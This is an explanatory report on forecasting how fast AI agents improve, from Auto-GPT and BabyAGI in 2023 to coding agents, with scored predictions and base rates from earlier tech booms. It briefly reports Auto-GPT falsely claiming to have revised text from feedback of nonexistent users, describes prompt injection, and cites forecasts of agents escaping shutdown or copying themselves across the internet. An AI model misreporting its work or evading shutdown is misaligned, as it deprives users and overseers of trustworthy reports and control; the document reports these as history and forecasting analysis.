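# Forecasting how fast AI agents improve, from Auto-GPT onward

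## The first public agents and how they worked

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, so that it can choose an action, see the result and continue towards a goal without a person writing a new instruction at each step. The model itself only produces text. The surrounding code, which developers call the scaffold, runs the loop, gives the model tools such as web search, and keeps a record of earlier results. Researchers had built such agents before 2023, but most people first heard of them that spring, when two open-source programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, ran OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, in a loop. Within days, people were predicting how fast agents would improve.

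OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, published Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, Richards had first wanted an agent that would email him AI news every day, and had found that existing models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning. The project's front page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described the program as an experiment. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist who wrote code on the side, released BabyAGI on 2 April. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima had hoped to automate a whole start-up and only later saw that the code worked better as a general agent for tasks.

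Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* put Auto-GPT at 7,300 lines of code and the first BabyAGI at fewer than 150. Neither project trained a model. Both sent requests to models that OpenAI already sold, so anything new about them was in how they arranged those requests.

That arrangement had forerunners. Chen read Auto-GPT's source code and, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, identified its loop as a modified form of ReAct. In ReAct, a 2022 method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, a model alternates written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia lookup. The *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023) lists ReAct alongside Toolformer, for which Timo Schick and colleagues trained a model to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar.

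### One pass of the loop

That April, the Vancouver developer Sully Omar tried to give an agent the job of doing market research on waterproof shoes. If BabyAGI had the same goal, and the web tools that other developers soon added, one pass might go as follows.

1. The user writes the objective ("research the market for waterproof shoes") and a first task ("draw up a list of tasks"). After the first pass the list holds entries such as "find the best-selling brands".
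2. The scaffold takes the top task and builds a prompt around it. In the version from LangChain, a popular toolkit for linking prompts together, the prompt states the objective, the tasks already completed and the current task, as LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* sets out.
3. The model replies with an action, say a web search for "best-selling waterproof hiking shoes". This reply is only text. The scaffold reads it, runs the search and passes the results back to the model, which condenses them into an answer.
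4. The scaffold writes the answer to a vector database, a store that retrieves passages by similarity of meaning, so that later prompts can include whatever seems relevant.
5. A further request gives the model the objective, the latest result and the remaining list, and asks for new tasks. "Compare the prices of the five leading brands" might be one.
6. A last request asks the model to put the list in order of priority. The top entry becomes the next task, and the pass begins again.

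Nakajima copied this routine from his own working day, in which he did the first task on his list, added tasks as they came up, and reordered everything at night. Kahn noted that Nakajima's original version did not carry out its answers at all. Without the tools in step 3, according to LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the program produces a list of tasks and no concrete results. The model also keeps no record of its own between requests, so the agent's continuity comes only from the text that the scaffold puts back into the prompt.

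Auto-GPT combines most of these steps into one request. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Each prompt contains the goals, a list of permitted commands and as much of the recent history as fits. The model must answer in a fixed format that a program can parse, with fields for its thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism, followed by a command and its arguments. Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, published the log of a run with goals about an investment portfolio. In the first pass, the reasoning field contained a remark about needing current information, the criticism field contained a warning against relying on one source, and the command was a Google search for "current state of the financial market".

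By default, the program then waited for the user's approval. The user could approve one step, approve the next hundred in advance, or switch on a continuous mode that ran without approval. Latent Space described that mode as very likely to go wrong and in need of close watching.

Each pass also cost money. OpenAI charged about 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of GPT-4 input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. A token is roughly three quarters of a word. A request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 12 cents, and a hundred such requests cost $12, whether or not the agent made progress.

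### What testers saw in April 2023

Omar's shoe agent drifted from waterproof shoes to shoelaces and got stuck there. Omar told Fast Company Middle East that such agents get confused and cannot recognise that they have already done something and are in a loop.

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware, who spent part of April with both programs, published the fullest test. In his best session, he asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an invented web design firm, including a privacy policy saying that the firm collects no user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Auto-GPT had produced three HTML files, but the privacy policy listed personal data that the firm might collect, and the home page praised a team of experienced developers that did not exist. In another session, on a Windows tutorial, Auto-GPT proposed trying the draft on a group of sample users. About ten seconds after Piltch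 approved the step, it reported that it had refined the text in response to their feedback, although there were no users and the text had barely changed.

BabyAGI was worse at keeping track of where it was in its task list. Piltch asked for five Windows how-to articles. The program wrote the first, replaced the whole list, and started again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept doing this until he shut it down. He could not find "a single practical use case" in which either program did a good job.

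Corin's runs went wrong in much the same way. The portfolio agent made two searches, downloaded a Forbes article, and then repeatedly tried to download it again, even after Corin suggested looking for mutual funds. On a second attempt, the agent produced a sensible five-step plan followed by the command "do_nothing". When Corin asked for some shares worth buying, it returned nearly the same plan and the same command. Corin then gave the agent an easier task, which was to find a simple, healthy recipe and save it to a file. The agent visited the same website several times, then recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup and gave a link that didn't work.

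Chen's example is a children's party. Asked to plan one, Auto-GPT opened by trying to read a file of the daughter's preferences, and no such file existed. Chen's judgement was that these agents described plausible solutions well and executed them badly, and the other reports fit that. Plans came out in good order almost every time. What failed was the fourth or tenth step, when a web page returned an error or an answer did not match the question. (The causes of these failures are a subject of their own.)

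People posted videos of agents that looked for sales leads, prepared podcasts or debugged software, and some users found Auto-GPT quicker for market research than typing prompts by hand. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed such claims in *On AutoGPT* that April and found little that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot couldn't already do in a conversation, though the agents perhaps needed somewhat less prodding from the user.

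Each of these reports is weak evidence on its own. Nobody ran the same task twenty times and counted successes. The reports mix two underlying models, because users without access to GPT-4 had to use the weaker GPT-3.5, and the code was changing daily. People are also more likely to post striking successes and comic failures than middling results. Still, testers working independently on websites, shares, recipes and shoes met the same few faults, so bad luck is unlikely to explain them. It seems safe to say that in April 2023 a public agent could not be trusted with a job of a few dozen steps, though nobody had measured how far it fell short.

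Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub on 21 April, 22 days after its release, according to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and the figure was widely repeated. A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user can add to a project for free without ever running the code, so stars measure attention. Testers could hardly find a use for Auto-GPT at the time, yet it had more stars than the programming language Go, and more than Kubernetes and Node.js, which a large part of the internet's servers depend on. BabyAGI had about 12,000 stars, roughly an eighth as many, but Piltch's tests suggest no eightfold difference in ability.

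Attention can still affect the pace of progress because it attracts developers. Chen counted almost 20 approved Auto-GPT plug-ins, up from 2 two weeks earlier. That count measures effort and doesn't show whether the agents improved. Nakajima has since archived the original BabyAGI as a September 2024 snapshot, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*.

### What a forecast can be about

In April 2023, many people thought AI agents would soon get much better. This prediction can mean at least three things, and some could come true without the others.

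Improvement in agents can be measured by test scores. Researchers fix a set of tasks, run an agent on them and count how many it completes. For the shoe example, a test might ask for the price of a particular boot in a particular shop and compare the reply with a stored answer. Scores are very useful because someone else can repeat the measurement next year on a newer agent. But tasks with stored answers are not a fair sample of the work people want done, which includes tasks like writing a good market report, where there is no stored answer to check against.

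Or the claim can be that an agent works reliably unaided, so that a person can hand over the whole job and use the result. An agent can score well and still not meet this standard. If it writes ten shoe reports and one contains invented sales figures, it scores 90%, but its user still has to check all ten because nothing shows which one is bad. Nathan Benaich, an investor whom Kahn interviewed, similarly distinguished what agents are suited for from how robust they are when the public gives them all kinds of odd tasks.

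Economic use, meaning whether people pay for agents and how much work they give them, is also distinct. It depends on price, the effort of checking the work, who is blamed for mistakes, and habit. It can lag behind ability for years, but it can also grow before agents are reliable, because a tool that needs constant supervision may still save its user time. Latent Space gives the example of Jasper, a text generator for writers, which went from nothing to $75 million in annual recurring revenue in two years even though it needed supervision.

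A forecaster who is right about one of these may be badly wrong about another, and many arguments over whether agents have "arrived" are between people who have different ones in mind. Most of the later measurements are meant to capture agents' capability in the first two senses.

### Base rates, trends and causal models

The simplest way to make a forecast is to look at how similar things went before. The forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and works out the base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in that class. If 5 of 20 suddenly popular programming tools were in wide use three years later, a new one starts with about a 25% chance. The method requires no understanding of how the tool works, and it is a useful check on enthusiasm. But the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of class. Latent Space likened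 the agents of 2023 to the self-driving cars of about 2015, which suggests a slow handover of control over a decade or more. Someone who thought of agents as ordinary software would have expected a faster handover. A single comparison is also only an analogy, and a base rate can't be calculated from it.

Forecasting from a trend requires measurements of one quantity at several dates. The forecaster fits a curve to them and extrapolates by extending it past the last data point. A quantity that starts at L and doubles every d months reaches L × 2^(t/d) after t months. In a hypothetical case, agents can finish tasks that take a person 10 minutes. If that length doubles every six months, it reaches 160 minutes in two years. If it doubles every nine months, it reaches only about 63. A modest error in the measured rate therefore becomes a large error in the forecast, and the error grows the further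 ahead the forecast extends. Forecasters could not do this calculation with the user reports of April 2023, because the reports covered different tasks and models and included no scores.

A causal model identifies what drives improvement and then predicts how those drivers will change. Piltch used a very simple one when he wrote that agents would get better if the language models did. Chen thought that volunteers could immediately improve the scaffold, through better web browsing and command selection, but that truly autonomous agents would also have to wait for better models. Mowshowitz put more weight on the scaffold and expected several large jumps as its parts improved, even with no other advance in AI. The disagreement affects how fast agents should be expected to improve, because volunteers can rewrite a scaffold in a weekend, while a new frontier model takes a well-funded laboratory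 many months.

A causal model can predict a change of speed, for instance when one of the drivers of progress runs out, while a fitted curve can only extend the past trend. But the forecaster must estimate every link in the model. If a result requires three things to go right, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 34%, and small changes to each estimate change that figure a lot.

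In practice people mix these methods, often without noticing. Someone who extends a trend assumes that whatever drove it will keep growing as before, which is a causal claim. Choosing a reference class also depends on a causal claim, since self-driving cars are a good guide to agents only if the same kind of difficulty holds both of them back.

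## What people predicted in spring 2023, and what happened

Much of the excitement in April 2023 came from recordings of single runs in which an agent found sales leads or fixed a bug while its owner watched. Anyone forecasting from such a recording first had to judge how strong the evidence was.

### What a demonstration is evidence of

A recorded success shows that an agent can do a job but gives little information about how often it succeeds, because viewers rarely know how many runs the owner discarded. Suppose an agent completes a job in 10% of runs, and its owner tries 20 times and posts the best attempt. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs would almost certainly produce a success too, and the two videos might look identical. A viewer who initially thought the two agents equally likely should be about 53% confident, after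 seeing a success, that it came from the better one. If the owner had announced a single run in advance and posted it regardless of the result, a success would have raised that confidence to 90%.

This selection happens even when nobody means to mislead. VentureBeat reported that AgentGPT, a browser version of the same idea, drew more than 280,000 users in its first nine days. If each user ran one job, and one job in a thousand came out well, about 280 people would have had something impressive to post. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, called Auto-GPT a fun experiment and thought most of the "cool demos" were "heavily cherry-picked".

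The arithmetic assumes that every run has the same 10% chance of success. An agent might instead always succeed at one job in ten and always fail at the other nine. Retrying a job it fails at would then achieve nothing, but an owner who tried different jobs would soon find the one that works and could demonstrate it live repeatedly. Those demonstrations would be good evidence that the agent can do that job, but poor evidence that it can do another.

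People may also have overrated the agents because they had seen GPT-4 do well in conversation. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, an April 2023 post by AI alignment researcher Seth Herd, had used Auto-GPT and BabyAGI for several days and was surprised that the agents could not write a series of blog posts from a list without going off topic. The commenter concluded that good results in chat had depended a lot on a person's constant hints and corrections.

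A forecaster can learn more from a lack of good demonstrations than from a handful of them. When thousands of people try something and the best result anyone posts is mediocre, the typical result is probably worse. If an agent could do some valuable job in 1% of runs, the chance that 1,000 attempts all failed would be about 1 in 23,000. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that users were boasting about very little. He acknowledged that most people would rather use a working agent than post about it, so the lack of success stories was not conclusive.

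Few people gave actual failure rates. Daniel Jeffries of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group, told VentureBeat that Auto-GPT's reasoning failed 15–30% of the time, but the article doesn't describe any test that produced the figure. If he meant that each step failed that often, and errors are independent and never corrected, a ten-step job would succeed between 3% and 20% of the time. Both impressive videos and disappointed users would then be common.

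Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, argued over the same distinction. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt* was open by March 2023 and had a deadline at the end of 2024. The AI had to design a site, build it and put it online from a text prompt alone, and could spend about $100. One trader pointed to Framer, a design tool that already made a decent landing page from a prompt. The question's creator rejected Framer, partly because a person still had to connect the links by hand, and later asked for success on 80–90% of a varied set of reasonable requests. Another trader complained that the real question was now whether the creator would be forced to admit that all reasonable prompts work. Late on, traders put the chance at 14%, although Framer had arguably already met the looser standard of producing a website from some prompt.

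A product that people must rely on is still at an early stage when it works 90% of the time. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, described a "march of nines", a remark quoted in the discussion of *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. A demonstration at 90% has reached the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first.

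### The predictions

Mowshowitz published the fullest list of predictions in April 2023. He warned that he could hardly tell whether to think in weeks, months or years, and he gave few dates. In the short term he expected agents to stay severely limited, with neither major accomplishments nor a string of major incidents. He thought the useful ones would be narrower than Auto-GPT, handling bounded tasks with clear subtasks, using methods already known to work, and often stopping to ask a person for help. Office assistants from Microsoft and Google would overshadow them for a while. Later, people would ask a chatbot for something and it would start an agent to do it.

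He guessed that agents would start to matter economically roughly when they could call a model of about GPT-4.5 class, or in about a year if such a model took a long time to arrive. He expected agents built on GPT-5 to be "much more robust, and a lot scarier". He also expected serious trouble from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. He thought that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents onto the internet that nobody could shut down.

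Mowshowitz also made predictions based on an experiment published that month, in which researchers at Stanford and Google filled a small virtual town with 25 characters, each run by a language model with a memory and a plan for its day. He expected early games of this kind within a few months, a popular and enjoyable one within the year even if the models hardly improved, and many in 2024. He also expected versions of these worlds to become the best-known use of virtual reality.

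Herd expected faster progress. He thought that within a year the internet would be full of bots "thinking" up things and doing them. His main reason was that the first programs had been easy to build. BabyAGI had taken something like three days, so improvements might come easily too. Two of his readers drew opposite conclusions from the programs' poor performance. One was alarmed that a bit of bad code around a model worked at all, and expected OpenAI and Google to do it in a much more principled way. This reader thought that within 18 months nobody would take comfort in GPT models not being agents. The other argued that if GPT-4 had the ability to work through a task, even a crude loop would have shown it. This reader therefore took Auto-GPT's failure as evidence against the whole approach, but allowed that GPT-5 or a cleverer design might still make it work.

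Swyx, the writer and podcaster behind Latent Space, compared AI agents to the self-driving cars of about 2015 and gave a rough timetable for their progress. Over the first decade, people would hand over some of the steering, then the monitoring, and then the job of stepping in when something goes wrong. One person would oversee many agents only in the following decade. He also predicted agent platforms, fleets of agents and social networks for AIs, but gave no dates for them.

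Sarah Constantin, another writer, expected much less. In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, also from April 2023, she argued that a dangerous goal-directed AI would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay the same when its representation of the world changes. She thought nobody was close to building either. According to Mowshowitz's summary, she did not expect such a system in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. Constantin later wrote in *Rethinking AI* that her argument was, at its core, scepticism that current methods would acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence.

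At least one forecast was also numerical. From 14 May to 10 June 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus asked when someone would first be reported to have used an agent like Auto-GPT to do significant real-world harm (*When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have...*, 2023). The 43 forecasters gave a median of 5 May 2024, with half of the probability between 30 November 2023 and 13 January 2025.

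### How the predictions turned out

General-purpose agents achieved little of practical value for the rest of 2023. In January 2024, researchers published VisualWebArena, a test of web tasks that involve images. A trader on Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* noted that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, completed 16.37% of the tasks, while people completed 88.70%. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer. On Manifold's *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?*, a user whose team had tried Devin reported that it could do simple tasks but not much more than the models it was built on could do.

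The large laboratories began to follow in October 2024, when Anthropic gave developers a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser, to American subscribers on its most expensive plan. Manifold's *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm* had a deadline of the end of 2024. It resolved NO on 1 January, 22 days before the release of Operator, which would probably have qualified.

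Agents first earned substantial revenue in programming. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that reads, edits and runs a programmer's code, as a preview in February 2025 and to the general public in May. By early February 2026, its annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion. According to AI Productivity, this figure was one reason AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *November Inflection*, on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand late that year, after almost four decades of programming. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described agents finishing very large software jobs when success was easy to check. According to Infobae's *Claude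 wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Some of this evidence again comes from demonstrations, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to show its best runs. Revenue is harder to explain by cherry-picking, because a customer who got one good run and ten bad ones would presumably stop paying.

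The table grades the main claims against these events and a few others. "None" means that the forecaster gave no date.

| Forecaster | Claim | Stated date | Outcome | Date of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Agents stay severely limited, with no major feats or string of incidents | "Short term" | Right | 2023 to early 2024 |
| Mowshowitz | The most useful agents do bounded tasks with known methods | "For a while" | Right | 2024 to 2025 |
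| Mowshowitz | Economic importance starts with a GPT-4.5-class model, or in about a year | About April 2024 as the fallback | Right about the model, about a year early on the date | Claude Code, February to May 2025 |
| Mowshowitz | GPT-5-class agents are much more robust | None | Right | August to November 2025 |
| Mowshowitz | A chatbot starts an agent on request | None | Right | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
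| Mowshowitz | Prompt injection is a major problem for agents | None | Right | By June 2025 |
| Mowshowitz | Agents are loose online with no means of shutting them down | End of 2023 | Wrong: no known case | None by the deadline |
| Mowshowitz | Early simulated worlds appear | "A few months" | Right | AI Town, August 2023 |
| Mowshowitz | A simulated world becomes popular | "Within the year" | Wrong | None by the deadline |
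| Mowshowitz | Simulated worlds become the best-known use of virtual reality | None | Has not happened | Open |
| Herd | The internet is full of bots that think things up and do them | April 2024 | Wrong on the date | Closest match: early 2026 |
| Swyx | Agent platforms, agent fleets and AI social networks exist | None | Right | 2025 to January 2026 |
| Swyx | People hand over control during the first decade and oversee many agents each in the second | About 2033, then 2043 | Much too slow for programming, open elsewhere | Late 2025 for programming |
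| Constantin | No goal-directed general AI in the 2020s | End of 2029 | Open | Not yet due |
| Metaculus | First report of significant harm done with an agent | Median 5 May 2024 | Happened, about 15 months after the median | August 2025 |

The forecast about GPT-4.5 looks very accurate. Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The close timing was partly luck, because Claude Code ran on Anthropic's own model, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.5 was never important for agents. But Mowshowitz had written "or similar", and he was about right about how capable a model agents would need. His fallback date of April 2024 was too early, since Devin was only a few weeks old then and hardly anyone could use it.

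The first clear case for the Metaculus question seems to be one that Anthropic reported in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A stricter or looser definition of "significant" harm would change the date. August 2025 is later than the forecasters' upper quartile, but a quarter of outcomes should fall that late even when forecasters are well calibrated, so this single case doesn't show that they were badly calibrated.

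No public record shows that any agent had escaped all control by the end of 2023. Most agents then depended on models running on OpenAI's servers, and one of Herd's readers pointed out that OpenAI could stop such an agent by cutting off its access. In an estimate shown beside Manifold's *When will an AI develop, maintain and evolve by itself*, traders gave a 78% chance that an AI would copy itself across the open internet like a virus before 2030.

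Herd's prediction of an internet "full" of bots is harder to date because "full" has no clear threshold, but April 2024 was clearly too soon. What he described probably best matches early 2026, when the open-source program OpenClaw let ordinary users keep an agent running all day. Moltbook, a forum meant for posts by AI agents, opened that January and also fulfilled swyx's prediction of a social network.

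Several other claims are too vague to grade. Mowshowitz expected scarier agents and "a number of large step-jumps" in capability. Herd thought the loop would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the underlying model. His reader's claim that something would be clear to everyone within 18 months has a deadline, October 2024, but no test. *2023 in AI predictions* shows one way to hold forecasters to their claims. Its compiler sets an email reminder for the date each prediction falls due, but most of the predictions on Mowshowitz's list have no such date.

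A forecast with a precise deadline can still be hard to score if its wording is vague. The Manifold question on whether Auto-GPT-style agents would "mostly work" by the end of 2024 stood at 17% near its close, while its creator was leaning towards resolving it at 50% or 75%. The creator had been impressed by o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, which no longer got stuck in odd loops. A trader who knew roughly the same facts replied that o1 produces a single answer and so isn't an agent, and that it still lost track of the task when run in a loop. Another Manifold question with the same deadline, *Will AI be able to generate an interactive web front-end*, was resolved at 25% as a compromise.

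### Which kinds of claim did well

Predictions about the direction of progress were the most accurate. People who said that agents would become much more capable were right, including those who thought little of Auto-GPT. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, for instance, calls AutoGPT "pretty bad" under a heading about agents becoming a bigger deal. These predictions deserve only modest credit, because so much money and effort was going into the field that improvement was likely. Predictions about prompt injection also deserve only modest credit, because security researchers had already demonstrated it in 2022.

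The reader who took Auto-GPT's failure as evidence against the whole approach was wrong about where agents were heading, though the first half of the argument was sound. A crude loop probably should have been enough to show whether GPT-4 could direct itself through a long task, and it showed that GPT-4 mostly could not. But the reader extended that verdict to later models, giving too little weight to the exception they had named themselves, GPT-5 or a cleverer design.

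Mowshowitz also got the order of events mostly right, which is more impressive because many orders were plausible. Narrow agents that worked under close supervision came before general ones. Ordinary chatbots and office assistants kept most people's attention through 2024, agents then appeared inside the chatbots, and people gave the agents more authority as they improved. He could predict this order without knowing how fast agents would improve, by asking which tasks would be safe and useful to hand over first.

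People were bad at predicting dates. Forecasts for the next twelve months mostly overestimated the speed of progress. Herd's bots, the uncontrolled agents and the popular simulated world did not appear by the predicted dates, and agents became economically important about a year later than predicted. Longer forecasts underestimated the speed of progress, at least for programming. Swyx did not expect one person to oversee many agents until after about 2033, but Tornhill was directing several by late 2025. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there are only a handful of forecasts, all by people who read one another, and the longer ones still have years to run outside programming.

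The most accurate date from this period came from a story, not a forecast. At a workshop in May 2023, participants wrote stories about how the world might look in 2030. In one that Metaculus published, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and OpenAI did release GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In the same story, a terrorist cell uses a model of that class to blackmail politicians across five countries in 2026, and nothing like that is known to have happened. Anyone who quoted only the GPT-5 date would be selecting a success, as the makers of the agent videos did.

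Herd, one of two forecasters who later reviewed their own views, wrote around the end of 2024 that progress had been "a bit slower" than he expected. Models had needed special training to reason well step by step, agents had struggled to read web pages without vision, and large companies had been more enthusiastic about models than about agents. He expected progress to speed up, and it did. His earlier argument from how easy agents were to build had been misleading because the first version of BabyAGI needed only abilities GPT-4 already had, while the improvements needed abilities it lacked.

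Constantin revised her view in the other direction. By mid-2024 she no longer stood by her post, and she expected the industry to build full minds sooner or later. She had assumed that researchers were too conformist, and investors too cautious, to back expensive or unusual work. She had also doubted that anyone would pay for robots trained with AI, but then the robot maker Figure AI raised $675 million. She still thought that current models lacked the goal-seeking of humans and other mammals. Events have not refuted the date she gave in 2023, but she has given up much of the reasoning behind it.

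Whether a predicted date looks right can also depend on what the forecaster means by an agent. In October 2025 Karpathy said that the "year of agents" would take a decade. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he attributed the conflict to definitions, because Karpathy meant something that a firm could hire in place of an employee or an intern. By March 2026 Karpathy was using an agent called Dobby to control his lights, heating, security and pool (Fortune, 2026). That is compatible with his forecast, because running a house is a much narrower job than an employee's.

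Predictions about specific uses were the least accurate. Mowshowitz described simulated worlds in more detail than any other application, but they remained a niche. He also mentioned customer service and planning people's days. He did not name programming, which became the first big market, even though most users of the program he was writing about were programmers. Swyx, who wanted AI junior developers, came closer. He noted that an agent that proposed fixes to open-source code had just won a hackathon.

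By early 2024, there was reason to expect agents to improve fastest at tasks like programming. In *The Dawning Age of Agents*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng observed that agents improve fastest where developers can experiment quickly and with little risk. An agent that reads the wrong web page, or writes bad code in a sealed-off test environment, does little damage, so its developers can try again at once. Experiments are riskier when a mistake could mean shipping the wrong product or moving a robot arm the wrong way. Ng also looked forward to agents that would spend minutes or hours on research before answering. Google released one in December 2024, and OpenAI released another in February 2025.

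## What earlier tooling booms and technology trends suggest

The forecasters of spring 2023 were wrong mostly about dates, which can be estimated from a base rate. Swyx used only one case for comparison, self-driving cars. With several cases, a forecaster can estimate the typical wait and how much waits vary.

### Four earlier booms

A forecaster first chooses a reference class. For Auto-GPT, a reasonable class is AI technologies that suddenly excited the public and drew in many developers. Expert-system shells in the 1980s, self-driving cars after 2005, the chatbot platforms of 2016 and the image generators of 2022 all fit. The boundaries of such a class are unclear. "Expert system" was about as vague in its day as "agent" is now, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) asked whether a payroll program might be one, since it embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes.

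The forecaster should choose the outcome before collecting dates, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever milestone suits the story. The first wait to measure runs from the first public excitement until developers offer or test many competing tools, say twenty or more. The second runs from then until dependable use, when ordinary customers routinely rely on the technology for some limited job without its developers there to help.

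An expert system gives advice by applying rules collected from human specialists. A shell is an expert system without the rules, which customers add themselves. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a good shell could handle hundreds of rules, and few systems ever had thousands. NIST (1982), then called the National Bureau of Standards, described expert systems as probably the "hottest" topic in AI. By August 1986, four leading companies and many smaller competitors were selling shells and similar tools for $1,500 to $65,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts ‘Experts’ in the Office*. Mackerle, in *A review of expert systems development tools*, listed 86 such tools and complained that there were too many on the market.

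Expert systems came into dependable use in about 1988. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) gave that as the year when anyone really interested could confirm that the technology worked. It estimated that several hundred medium or large systems were working by early 1990. An earlier date is defensible, depending on what counts as use. A 1985–86 exhibit, now in the Computer History Museum's archive, mentioned several hundred expert systems in industry, while Bruce Buchanan's *Expert systems* (1986) listed only about sixty in field tests or routine use.

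Self-driving cars took much longer. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and the excitement dates from then. By the end of 2016 about twenty companies held permits to test self-driving cars in California. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, didn't open paid driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

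Facebook opened its Messenger app to chatbots in April 2016, and by July developers had added more than 11,000. Most were poor, and The Information reported in February 2017 that Facebook's bots could handle only about 30% of requests without human help. Dependable use arguably came in February 2024, when the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. Even that date is early, because Klarna later resumed hiring people for this work after quality suffered. Almost nothing in the assistant came from the 2016 chatbot platforms.

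Image generation was the quickest. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download in August 2022, and by December developers had built web interfaces, Photoshop plug-ins and phone apps around it. In September 2023 Adobe added Generative Fill to the standard version of Photoshop for commercial use. Generative Fill does a bounded job, adding or replacing part of a picture. People who wanted a poster with every word spelled correctly had to wait until about March 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator.

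The table gives the waits in years. For coding agents, the boom starts with Auto-GPT. Latent Space reported clones, extensions, agent managers and frameworks within two weeks. Dependable use began sometime between May 2025, when Claude Code became generally available, and that November, when many programmers noticed a turning point.

| Boom | Public excitement | Many tools | Dependable use | Excitement to tools | Tools to dependable use | Whole wait |
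|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system shells | 1982 | 1986 | 1988 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Self-driving cars | October 2005 | Late 2016 | October 2020 | 11.2 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Chatbot platforms | April 2016 | July 2016 | February 2024 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Image generators | August 2022 | December 2022 | September 2023 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Median of the four | | | | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Coding agents | April 2023 | April 2023 | May to November 2025 | Under 0.1 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

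Coding agents went from excitement to dependable use faster than every earlier boom except image generation. Once the tools existed, reaching dependable use took close to the median time for these booms.

But nobody could have drawn up this table in April 2023, because chatbots had gone seven years without success and image generators were too recent to help. A forecaster using the whole wait would have had 6 years for expert systems, 15 for self-driving cars and at least 7 for chatbots, which gives a median of at least 7 years and a date of 2030 or later. Agents already had plenty of tools, so a more careful forecaster would have counted only the wait that remained after each earlier technology reached that point. That was 2 years for expert systems, 3.8 for self-driving cars and at least 6.8 for chatbots. The median of 3.8 years points to early 2027, which is more than a year after the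 actual date but much closer to it than 2030.

Four cases are very few. If a fifth came from the same pool, there would be a 40% chance that its wait fell outside the range of the first four, which runs from about one year to fifteen. A single judgement can also change the median. If the chatbot platforms of 2016 are counted as never having become dependable, because a different technology did the job in the end, the median of the whole wait rises from 6.9 years to 10.5.

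### What happened to forecasts made during a boom

The expert-system boom is old enough that we can check the forecasts made at its height. The consulting firm DM Data, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, estimated that expert-system software sales were $74 million in 1985 and predicted $385 million for 1988 and $570 million for 1989. Cutter Information Corp. later put the income of American tool vendors at $87.8 million and $104.7 million in those years, so the predictions look about four and five times too high. The two firms may not have counted the same things, and the research company Ovum reported figures about twice as high as Cutter's, but DM Data's predictions were more than double even Ovum's figures. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) mentions a higher forecast of a $4 billion market, which was about ten times too high.

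DM Data forecast growth averaging about 67% a year from 1985 to 1989. It expected growth to slow from almost 90% in the first year to under 50% in the last, but growth slowed far more than that.

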